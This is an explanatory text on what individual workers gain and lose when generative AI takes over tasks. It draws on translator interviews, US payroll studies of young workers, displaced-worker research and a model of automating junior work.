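# What individual workers gain and lose when AI takes over tasks they value

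## Tasks, jobs and what a worker gets from them

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Most research on it has studied employment and wages, but people get more from work than pay, and someone who spent years learning a skill may lose some of these other benefits when software takes that skill over. Earlier waves of automation mainly took over routine tasks. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) note in *When AI Does the Work* that generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, is now used for writing, generating ideas and other creative work.

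For example, a freelance translator might have written every translation from scratch until her agency began running the source text through an AI system and paying her a lower rate to correct the result. She might correct drafts fast enough to earn more per hour than before, or she might earn less and find the work dreary. She might move to clients who won't use machine translation for clinical trial documents, or take a different job and translate at weekends. The agency might stop sending her work altogether. As a customer, she also pays less for subtitled films and translated manuals, and she may own shares, through a pension fund, in the companies that profit.

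Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), a feature on a Chinese business news site, profiles four translators in a shrinking market. Anna, who founded a translation company, narrowed it to medical work and charges direct clients up to 8,000 yuan for a day's interpreting. Xia Tian took a compliance job at a drug company and still makes 110,000 to 160,000 yuan a year from translation on the side. Pan Ting also kept translation as a sideline. Tianyi, who had a gift for interpreting, left for a job in another field and regrets giving up the dream. AI only partly explains these changes, since the pandemic had already halved the income of Anna's company and foreign firms had cut back in China. Four interviews can show the range of outcomes but not how common each one is.

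The job can also get worse for workers who stay in the occupation. In FT Chinese's *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a translator from Chinese explains that correcting a machine draft means checking the Chinese and the English at once. "It's two or three times harder than pure translation work," the translator says, and the agencies pay half as much. Another describes rushing to protect an hourly rate while fearing that an error will slip through. *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that interpreters at LanguageLine Solutions still had their jobs but described heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

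### Tasks, exposure and actual use

A task is a unit of work, such as checking the terminology in a contract. A job is one person's bundle of tasks, and an occupation is a group of similar jobs. Two translators share an occupation but may have quite different jobs if one spends the morning on the phone with clients and the other types all day. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030 from the company that makes the AI system Claude, treats every job as a bundle of tasks. In its example, a nurse has tasks that AI leaves unchanged, tasks it augments, tasks it automates and new tasks it creates. A translator who now corrects machine drafts is doing a largely new task, which has replaced the one she trained for.

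The exposure of an occupation is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. People often mistake it for a measure of what AI already does. Huxiu's estimate that AI can handle 95% of ordinary written translation, for example, does not mean that AI now does 95% of that work. A review by Brookings, a US think tank, distinguishes exposure from usage, which is how much people in an occupation already use AI. Several clerical occupations rank high on exposure and low on usage. Published measures of exposure also differ somewhat from one another.

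Workers' use of AI can differ widely from what exposure scores predict. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans. They showed each person the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Respondents ticked the tasks they did, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. The standard exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because they lack the technical skills or run into privacy and compliance rules, while people with a lot of autonomy use it even where the scores predict little use.

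Logs of conversations with AI systems record real use, but whoever classifies a conversation usually cannot see the user's occupation. In an OpenAI dataset, more than 15% of the chats were classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Most people who edit do so while preparing a report or a legal document, which O\*NET counts as a different task.

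AI can automate a task by doing it in a person's place, or complement a person by helping them while they still do the task. Anthropic's index of Claude use similarly distinguishes between delegating to the model and collaborating with it. A translator who asks AI for three renderings of an idiom and then writes her own sentence is using it as a complement. If her agency has AI write the draft instead, it has automated the drafting.

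Automating a task does not necessarily hurt the person who used to do it. Bick and colleagues write that tasks a technology performs tend to lose value in the labour market, while complementary tasks it cannot do tend to gain value. A translator whose drafting is automated comes out ahead if drafting was the dull part of her job and clients pay well for the advice that goes with it, but not if drafting was most of what she sold.

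Delegating a task to AI can also help one worker while taking work away from another. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% of whom said that AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. The respondents probably see this as help, but the survey did not collect the views of the contractors who used to do the work.

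### How much working time involves AI

By late 2026 AI systems could draft and translate text, write software, analyse data and work as agents, which carry out a chain of steps without a person directing each one. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied a firm that had rebuilt its work around these systems. They found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Output per person rose in code, sales and contracts, and human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic sells these tools and is a very unusual employer, so its experience is better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

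Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on the same survey programme as Bick and colleagues, estimates that 40.5% of employed Americans used generative AI for work in August 2026, but in only 5.3% of all working hours. The estimated time saved was 2.1% of hours. In a 40-hour week, that is an average of about two hours of use and 50 minutes saved per worker, including the majority who do not use it.

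The share of hours has risen overall, though unevenly. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, so the August figure is lower than the previous one. These are people's own estimates, from about 5,000 respondents per wave, and one lower quarter is weak evidence of a real decline. Nikolova and colleagues cite a range of 1.5% to 2.8% of hours for the European countries surveyed in early 2026, compared with 5.2% in the United States.

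Few workers are close to the 5.3% average. In science occupations, the share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 3% to about 10% in the three quarters to the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, though some of that jump is probably noise from a small group. People in the same occupation differ too. Bick and colleagues found no task for which more than 70% of the workers who do it use AI, and for most tasks the share is under half. Among people who had used AI at work in the past week, the US Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that a quarter saved less than an hour, 31% saved one to two hours, 15% saved three to four, and another 15% saved more than that. But in Epoch AI's survey, about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

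The same thing can happen with pay and with how people feel about their work. Suppose two translators, Marta and Jonas, share an office. After the agency brings in AI drafts, Marta spends more time with clients and earns €6,000 a year more, while Jonas corrects drafts all day and earns €6,000 a year less. Average pay in the office has not changed, so a study of the occupation that compared averages would find that AI had no effect on wages, even though it changed what both translators earn.

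### A four-term account for one person

To keep track of what happens to Marta and to Jonas separately, it helps to write down everything that can change for one person:

change in well-being = change in labour income + change in income from ownership and transfers + gain from cheaper goods + money value of the change in the non-monetary value of work

All four terms are amounts per year. Labour income is pay from a job or from self-employment. Income from ownership and transfers covers dividends, rents, pension returns, benefits and other state payments, net of tax. The gain from cheaper goods is roughly the quantity of each good the person buys multiplied by the fall in its price, added up over all goods. Someone who spends €2,000 a year on services that become 10% cheaper gains about €200. The last term is the money value of changes in what the job is like for the person, apart from pay.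 It is the rise in income that would make up for a change for the worse, or the fall in income that would cancel out a change for the better.

With invented figures, the two translators might look like this:

| Change per year | Marta | Jonas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour income | +€6,000 | −€6,000 | €0 |
| Ownership and transfers | +€200 | +€1,000 | +€600 |
| Cheaper goods | +€300 | +€300 | +€300 |
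| Non-monetary value of work | −€1,500 | −€4,000 | −€2,750 |
| Total | +€5,000 | −€8,700 | −€1,850 |

Marta misses the drafting but is clearly better off. Jonas gets a tax credit that covers a sixth of his lost pay, and nothing in the table makes up for losing the work he liked.

This account is a bookkeeping device that keeps a gain in one line from hiding a loss in another and keeps anyone from counting the same loss twice. It doesn't explain the gains and losses, and it also has three weaknesses. Its terms move together, since losing a job takes away the pay and the colleagues at once. The value people put on a non-monetary loss depends on how the question is asked, because they may demand far more to give up work they like than they would have paid to get it. And €1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the account suits one person at a time, and the average in the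 bottom row of the table deserves little weight.

*Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning* (Stevenson, 2019) makes a similar split between money and the other things a job provides. It separates whether a society can distribute income fairly from whether people can find fulfilling ways to spend their time. Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, expects lost income to be an easier problem to solve than lost status. In a 2017 poll that Stevenson cites, none of 41 leading economists disagreed that robots and AI were likely to create benefits large enough to compensate the workers they hurt. The question covered only lost wages, not other losses. It also did not ask whether anyone would actually pay the compensation, and Stevenson reports more scepticism on that point.

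The rest of the text fills in these four terms.

### Pricing what a job gives besides pay

The non-monetary value of work is what a job gives a person besides pay, such as purpose, company, structure, recognition and enjoyment. For a translator, it might include the pleasure of finding the right word. Strain, boredom and long hours reduce it, so a worker whose hours fall while pay stays the same gains non-monetary value. Nikolova and colleagues distinguish the meaning of a task, or how significant one activity seems, from the meaning of work, a judgement on the whole job. A nurse, for example, can find the job deeply meaningful but the paperwork pointless.

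Economists put a price on the pleasant and unpleasant parts of a job using the compensating wage difference, which is the extra pay an employer must offer to fill an unpleasant job or the pay people forgo for a pleasant one. A translator who could earn €43,000 translating patents but chooses novels at €38,000 forgoes €5,000. Nikolova and colleagues review laboratory experiments in which people worked harder at a task, and in some cases accepted lower pay, when they believed it served some purpose than when they expected the result to be ignored or thrown away. The tasks were short, so the experiments provide little evidence about what a career is worth.

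A worker's rent is how much better their job is for them than their next best option. Suppose the translator earns €40,000 a year and could get an office job paying €34,000, but would want another €4,000 a year to put up with its dullness. Her rent is €10,000 a year. If she loses her job and can move straight into the office job, she loses that amount each year. Any time without work adds to the loss.

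Rent also limits how far an employer can worsen a job before the worker leaves. If translators could all move to equally good work without losing anything, harder work would have to bring higher pay, or nobody would stay. The translator in the Financial Times article describes harder work for lower pay. One explanation is that translators had rents to lose and the agencies took them. Another is that translators' alternatives got worse at the same time, as more agencies switched to machine drafts. Interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

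Either measure can mislead on its own. Compensating wage differences depend on the people an employer only just manages to attract, so they understate the loss to those who care most about the craft. A worker's rent can grow just because her alternatives get worse. If AI also reduces the number of office jobs and the translator's next best offer drops from €34,000 to €28,000, her rent rises from €10,000 to €16,000. She would then lose more by losing her job, although the job itself has not improved.

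## Young workers who are not hired

A graduate whom an agency would once have hired, but now doesn't, loses a rent much as a dismissed translator does, although she never held the job. Suppose an agency has twenty translators, and each year two leave and two graduates replace them. If AI drafts let the agency stop replacing those who leave, it will have fourteen translators after three years without dismissing anyone. The loss falls on the six graduates it would have hired, who may never learn that the posts existed.

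Large companies in South Korea used to recruit new software engineers in cohorts, so the drop in junior hiring was easy to see there. According to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of software engineering, the leading technology companies have stopped this open recruitment and now hire experienced people as they need them. Job postings in the IT sector fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% of postings were entry-level. It is hard to say how much of this generative AI caused. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), researchers asked managers whether they would use AI instead of hiring another entry-level worker. Managers were about half a point less willing on a five-point scale when the tasks were complex, so the simplest junior jobs look most at risk. The study measured stated intentions rather than actual hiring.

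### Payroll evidence from the United States

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. The study follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and divides occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI.

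Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers the exposed occupations had at the start, they had about 89 at the end, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the rest.

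The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost jobs, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by 2%, while employment at all ages grew by 6%, including 4% growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job loss from AI.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. This counts against some rival explanations, such as a general slump in office work, which should have hurt older staff as well.

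The gap among young workers opened because, after 2022, firms' hiring of them weakened more in exposed occupations than elsewhere. Separations, which include resignations and dismissals, also fell, and among the young they fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Young people who already had exposed jobs mostly kept them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's index to see whether people in each occupation use Claude mainly to automate their work or to complement it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where automating use was common. Employment growth in an occupation one standard deviation (a measure of spread) higher on automating use was roughly 10% lower at ages 22 to 25 and about 4% lower at ages 26 to 30, and the gap shrank further with age. Complementary use had no clear link to the employment of young workers and went with slightly faster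 growth among workers over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI plays some part, because interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. However, the data come from users of one AI system, who may not be typical of their occupations.

Some of the study's other results are weaker, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are describing a pattern, not estimating what AI caused.

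Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then fell back relative to other occupations. The boom had unwound by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Exposed occupations have since declined to about 17 percentage points below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, so the decline is more than a return to normal.

Controlling for education changes the estimate more. Employment of the young grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference is 9 points. In a slightly different sample of firms it is 6 points, which chance could explain. Language models are good at knowledge that people have written down, which is what universities mostly teach, so the control may remove part of AI's effect. Or graduates may have had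 a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the estimate with the control is better.

The gap also looks smaller outside ADP's clients. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources match closely.

Earlier versions of the study reported shortfalls of 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from regressions that adjusted for what else was happening at each firm. By the simple measure used for the 19% figure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so the rise was less steep than the reported figures suggest. The firm-adjusted estimate for the most exposed fifth has shrunk from about 11% to 5% after improvements to the data, and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth has held up at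 around 12%. The simple gap is large and growing, but it is much less certain how much of it remains after adjustment.

Government records give some support for this. In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

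### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If firms are hiring fewer young workers, more young workers should be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer enrolled. Because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. According to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026), the summer rate was 7.3% in 2026, compared with 7.8% in 2024 and 6.3% in 2022.

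Fairlie and Wu then added "sidelined" graduates, who want a job but are not actively looking. This raised the rate by nearly two points, but the rate still did not increase significantly in 2026. Young graduates also did not do significantly worse than older graduates or people their own age without a degree.

These results are compatible with the payroll evidence because a computer science graduate who wanted to write software and now manages a shop is missing from the count of young developers but is employed in the unemployment figures. In the payroll data, too, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of what young workers lost in exposed ones.

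If many graduates were settling for other work, the share in jobs that don't require a degree should also have risen. It has risen only slightly in three years, according to *Class of 2026* (2026), a report by the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank. This suggests a modest shift, but the measure misses graduates who, for example, wanted to be analysts and became teachers, because both jobs require a degree.

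The Danish evidence fits less well with a large role for AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found the same early-career decline in exposed occupations as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young staff more, or hire fewer young people, than other workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects above 2% on earnings and recorded hours.

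Their records stop in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Even in workplaces with no chatbot policy, about 40% of workers had used one on the job, so the comparison group had partly adopted AI too. And if firms of all kinds hire less because they expect AI to do more soon, hiring will look similar at adopters and non-adopters. In the United States, however, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) found slower junior hiring inside firms that adopted generative AI.

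By contrast, another US study, by the payments company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs, found that entry-level headcount grew by 12% over two years at the firms that invested most in AI (reported in Gaines, 2026, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*). Those firms may have been growing quickly anyway, so the increase is weak evidence of how AI affected their hiring.

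Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, told Gaines that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and that firms hesitate to hire beginners they would have to train remotely. According to The Daily Upside, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the post-pandemic rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work. Their unemployment rate rose from 3.1% to 3.7%, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points.

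Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that controlling for remote work barely changes the gap they measure. Lambert and Schindler had found that the link with AI disappears once they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's data, the link with AI remained and the link with remote work disappeared, so the result evidently depends heavily on the data set.

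*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares the recent fall in young workers' employment in exposed industries with earlier falls, each measured relative to other industries and to older workers. The recent fall is about 16%. The same industries had falls of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008 recession, long before generative AI. Young office workers apparently do worse than others in many kinds of bad times. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, and this time they did not.

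It seems most plausible that fewer young Americans are entering occupations exposed to AI, that most of those who do not get in find other work, and that AI explains part of the drop, though nobody has established how much. The Danish results make it unlikely that chatbots alone had caused much of the decline by the end of 2024.

### Junior work as training

Even a modest drop in junior hiring could matter later, because junior work is also how people learn. A young lawyer reviews contracts and looks up precedents for years before she advises clients. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes such tasks as a curriculum. If AI takes over these tasks, a law firm saves money now but may lack experienced lawyers in ten years.

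In *Immiserizing Automation* (2026), Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia work out when this would make a whole economy poorer. In their model everyone works for two periods, which can stand for the two halves of a career. People choose between a "traditional" sector, which pays the same in both halves, and a "modern" sector, where they must do junior tasks in the first half before they can do senior tasks in the second. People differ in how good they are at modern work. Since the interest rate is positive, money earned early is worth more than money earned late.

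Suppose a worker could earn €30,000 a year throughout her career in the traditional sector, or €21,500 as a junior and €43,000 as a senior in the modern one. Suppose also that €1.50 in the second half of her career is worth €1 in the first. One year from each half is then worth a total of 21,500 + 43,000/1.5, or about €50,200, in the modern sector and 30,000 + 30,000/1.5, or €50,000, in the traditional one, so she narrowly chooses the modern career.

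Then a machine arrives that does junior tasks for 10% less than a junior costs. Competition pushes junior pay down to €19,350. Seniors now have cheaper support, which makes their own work more valuable, and with the formula in the model their pay rises to about €45,300. The modern career is now worth about €49,600, so she takes the traditional job. She would have averaged over €32,000 a year in modern work and will now average €30,000. Pay equals output in this model, so the economy loses the difference too. (The example holds the interest rate fixed. In the full model it can change, but the modern sector still shrinks.)

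The result holds only if the machine replaces junior tasks, not senior ones, and the savings are small. If it replaced senior tasks, junior pay would rise and more people would start such careers. If it were much cheaper than a junior, it would raise output by more than the economy loses when people avoid the career. The loss also takes time to appear, because output rises at first while the existing seniors are still at work. Those seniors gain because they get the higher senior pay without having had the lower junior pay, so any policy that prevented the loss would leave someone worse off.

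Asriyan and colleagues test the idea on industrial robots, which took over more junior tasks than senior ones in the United States. Where robots replaced mainly junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce aged, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. They calculate that, for realistic cost savings, robots raised total output, but people leaving the labour force cancelled almost all the growth in GDP. Nobody can run the same test for generative AI yet, because any shortage of senior workers would not appear until the 2030s.

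The model also differs from the payroll data. In the model, junior pay falls until everyone who still wants a junior job has one, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay hardly moved and firms hired fewer people. A model by Enrique Ide, which Afrouzi and colleagues summarise, comes closer to these findings. In Ide's model, beginners in effect pay for their training by accepting low wages, and when wages can't fall below some floor, firms automate junior work even where training would have been worth more to society.

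Afrouzi and colleagues offer another reason firms might train too few people. Workers take their skills with them when they change jobs, so a firm that keeps junior tasks for people pays the full cost while its competitors share the benefit. In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, unlike that of Asriyan and colleagues, AI can help experienced people create new tasks for beginners. If there is a lot to learn on the job, the economy can then settle into either of two states. In one, cheaper AI leads to more new tasks and more learning. In the other, firms automate entry-level work until nobody learns anything. Because the same technology can lead to either state, falling junior hiring today doesn't prove that the economy is heading for the second.

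### What a person loses who cannot enter

Irene Chang, one of the graduates Gaines interviewed, studied industrial engineering at Georgia Tech. She had sent about 450 applications and had 19 interviews but no offers. She suspects that AI is part of the reason. Neither she nor anyone else can check, because studies of this kind measure the shortfall in jobs for a group and can't identify which applicants would otherwise have been hired.

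A worker's loss can start small and grow. Suppose a translation graduate would have started at €28,000 and takes an office job at €27,000 instead. She earns €1,000 less in the first year. By the time she would have been an experienced translator, she is losing €10,000 a year, the full rent of the translator in the earlier example. Comparing only starting salaries would leave out most of this loss.

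The fees and time a translator spent on training are gone whether or not an agency hires her, so they aren't part of the loss from not being hired. They do count in judging whether different training would have left her better off. Adding them to the pay she missed would count part of the same loss twice, because the training was meant to lead to that pay.

She also loses the non-monetary value of work she had chosen and prepared for. She can recover some of it by translating poems in the evening, but a trained nurse can't nurse at home, and an engineer is unlikely to build a bridge as a hobby. Even the translator goes without the corrections from experienced colleagues that would have made her good. She gets no severance pay and usually no unemployment insurance, which depends on past earnings. But she is young enough to train for something else, and some people in her position will end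 up in work they like better.

Waiting for another chance is also risky. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed, where US entry-level postings fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026 while senior postings rose by 14.7%. People with more than ten years' experience sent 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs, more than any other group. A graduate who tries again next year will compete with them as well as with new graduates.

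## What losing a job to technology costs in pay

Displaced workers are people who lost a job because their employer cut it, not through their own fault or choice. They have a record of past pay, unlike graduates who were never hired, so researchers can measure how the job loss affected their income.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 7.4 million Americans who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 because their workplace closed or moved, there wasn't enough work, or their employer abolished their position. The previous survey counted 6.3 million for 2021 to 2023. Of the 7.4 million, 3.3 million had held the job for at least three years. In January 2026, 66% of these 3.3 million were employed again, 18% were unemployed and 16% had left the labour force. The survey doesn't list technology as a reason, so these figures show the scale of job loss in general but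 not AI's share of it.

### How a lost job lowers pay for years

The obvious loss is pay while out of work. A translator on €40,000 a year who needs six months to find another job loses €20,000 in earnings. Any unemployment benefit she gets counts as a transfer in the four-term account.

Her next job will often pay less too. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), a study of Pennsylvania in the 1980s, lists several reasons. Some of what she knows is useful only to her old employer, such as which terms each client insists on. She may also have changed jobs several times before finding one that suited her, and a new search may not end as well. Some firms pay above the going rate, because a union won it or because better-paid staff work better, and a worker who leaves such a firm will probably get only the going rate elsewhere.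 Some people also accept low pay early in their careers in return for higher pay later, and may be laid off before they get it.

When a factory closes because it lost its main customer, a welder's skills are still worth as much to the factory across town. If a machine can do the welding, those skills lose value at every employer at once, and the welder may have to start near the bottom of the pay scale in another occupation. This is the main reason to expect workers to lose more pay when they lose a job to technology than when they lose it for other reasons.

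### Measuring the loss in Pennsylvania

Jacobson and colleagues used the quarterly earnings that firms reported to the state for tax purposes, for 5% of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986. They studied people who had been with the same firm since at least 1974 and left it between 1980 and 1986, when the firm had shrunk by 30% or more from its peak in the late 1970s. Few people leaving such firms were likely to have resigned or been dismissed for bad work. The study compared them with workers who stayed with one employer throughout.

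Comparing each person's pay before and after the job loss would have been simpler, but it understates the damage. Pay often starts to fall a year or two before the job ends, as overtime dries up and temporary layoffs begin. The worker would also have had pay rises if the job had lasted. So Jacobson and colleagues calculated

loss = (change in displaced workers' pay) − (change in retained workers' pay)

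with both changes measured from the years 1974 to 1979, before the trouble started.

Average pay for people who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 fell by $2,100, from about $21,900 a year in the base period to $19,800 in 1986, in 1987 dollars. Over the same years, the retained workers' pay rose by $3,100. The estimated loss in 1986 was therefore $5,200, which is 24% of what the displaced workers used to earn and more than twice the fall in their own pay.

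Across all the displaced workers, the loss five years after leaving averaged about 25% of 1979 earnings and showed little sign of shrinking. Lower pay in later jobs cost them much more in total than unemployment did. Even those who found work in the same industry lost a lot.

The study probably understates the loss in one respect, because it leaves out about a quarter of the long-serving workers who left their firms. These workers never again had earnings on record in Pennsylvania. Some had moved away or become self-employed, but others were probably out of work. Counting all of them as earning nothing would raise the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points.

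In another respect the study may overstate the loss. An earlier version, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's working paper *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), explains that it compares displaced workers with workers who keep their jobs for the rest of the period. But a worker who survives one round of cuts may lose the job in the next. Employers may also lay off people whose pay was already growing slowly, so the working paper allows each worker's pay to grow at its own rate.

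The 25% pay loss is also not typical of displaced workers in general. People with this much seniority made up only about 18% of displaced workers nationally. Western Pennsylvania had double-digit unemployment in the 1980s, and pay losses were especially large in depressed areas and heavily unionised factories.

### Workers whose jobs technology removed

The Pennsylvania records don't show why each firm shrank. A study that the investment bank Goldman Sachs wrote for investors looks specifically at technology. According to *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune, the bank's economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels identified the occupations in which technology had cut employment most in each decade since 1980. They then followed more than 20,000 people, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and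 others in the 1980s, through government surveys that interview the same people repeatedly.

People who lost a job in one of these occupations took about a month longer to find another than other displaced workers did. Wallace writes in *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment* that their pay after inflation was more than 3% lower when they returned to work, while the drop for other displaced workers was negligible. Many had moved into more routine jobs that needed less analysis and less dealing with people.

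The gap then widened over the ten years after the job loss, as their real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. If pay rose by 30% over the decade for a worker who kept her job, it would rise by about 20% for the displaced worker, who would end up earning about 8% less.

This is much less than the 25% in Pennsylvania, but the two studies cover different people. Jacobson and colleagues studied only workers with at least six years at a collapsing firm. Mei and Rindels included people who had been in their jobs only a short time, and who did better. Some of the 10 points may also have causes other than job loss. Pay in shrinking occupations probably grew slowly even for people who stayed in them, and a comparison with never-displaced workers in general would include that slow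 growth in the cost of displacement.

When the job loss came in a recession, the extra time that technology-displaced workers spent unemployed grew by about three weeks. The gaps in their risk of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labour force each grew by five percentage points.

### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected calls by hand, and the job was one of the most common for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US network. It converted cities at different times, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare cities that had changed over with cities that had not.

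Mechanisation removed most telephone operators' jobs, but young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as before. They went into clerical and service jobs, including some new kinds of work. The women who were operators when their exchange changed over did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them through census records and found that ten years later they were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation or not working. These losses were not visible in the total employment of young women in those cities.

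The pattern with generative AI in the United States has so far been nearly the opposite. Hiring of young people has slowed, while experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs. The speed of the change may partly explain the difference. A telephone exchange that switched to dialling needed far fewer operators almost at once, but a firm whose staff use AI for a few more tasks each year can shrink by not replacing people who leave.

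According to 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, Goldman Sachs studied 25 occupations that earlier technology hit especially hard, including telephone operators, proofreaders, bank tellers and photo processors. Employment in them fell by about 25% on average within five years, and by nearly 60% for photo processors. Hiring rates fell in 13 of the 25, by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year. The share of workers leaving each year rose in 19, by an average of 3.8 points. So most of the decline came from people leaving their jobs, although the figures include resignations as well as dismissals.

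### The first AI layoffs

Employers have attributed few layoffs to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's count of 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026. That equals less than 3% of the 7.4 million displaced workers in the official survey, which covers a slightly shorter period.

The count includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI, so it misses firms that shrink without announcing layoffs. It may also include jobs that AI can't do. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the individual jobs. A company might dismiss a marketing team to pay for computing power and call this an AI layoff.

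Employers' stated reasons for job cuts also vary widely from month to month. According to Challenger's firm, US employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, and for only 1,265 in October. AI's abilities probably had little to do with that drop. Asking dismissed workers wouldn't settle whether AI caused the cuts either, because they often know only the reason their employer gave.

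Goldman's October 2026 analysis looks at occupations rather than stated reasons for job loss. According to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026), Mei used the Displaced Worker Supplement, the survey behind the official figures. The survey runs every two years and covers jobs people lost in the previous three years. The sample included more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025.

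Workers who lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after the loss. Workers aged 35 and over took about five extra weeks to return to full-time work. Those under 35 took about three extra weeks and went through fewer temporary jobs on the way. These effects are about as large as the short-run effects of earlier technologies.

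However, someone who lost a job in an exposed occupation didn't necessarily lose it to AI, and a programmer may search for longer because technology firms are hiring less for other reasons. The survey took place in January 2026, when hardly anyone who lost a job in 2025 had had a full year to find another, so the one-year figure is probably a projection from shorter periods. People who lost exposed jobs in 2025 can also be only a small part of the 15,000, so the difference between five weeks and three could well be due to chance. Mei writes that it is too early to compare workers by education or region.

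The analysis contains little about pay. The best recent figures on pay come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and cover long-serving workers who lost full-time jobs for any reason and had found full-time work again. About 49% of them earned at least as much as before, compared with 62% in the previous survey. AI probably explains little of this fall, since manufacturing was the largest single source of the job losses. Inflation may explain part of it, because wages rose unusually fast from 2021 to 2023, which made it easier then to match an old salary in dollars.

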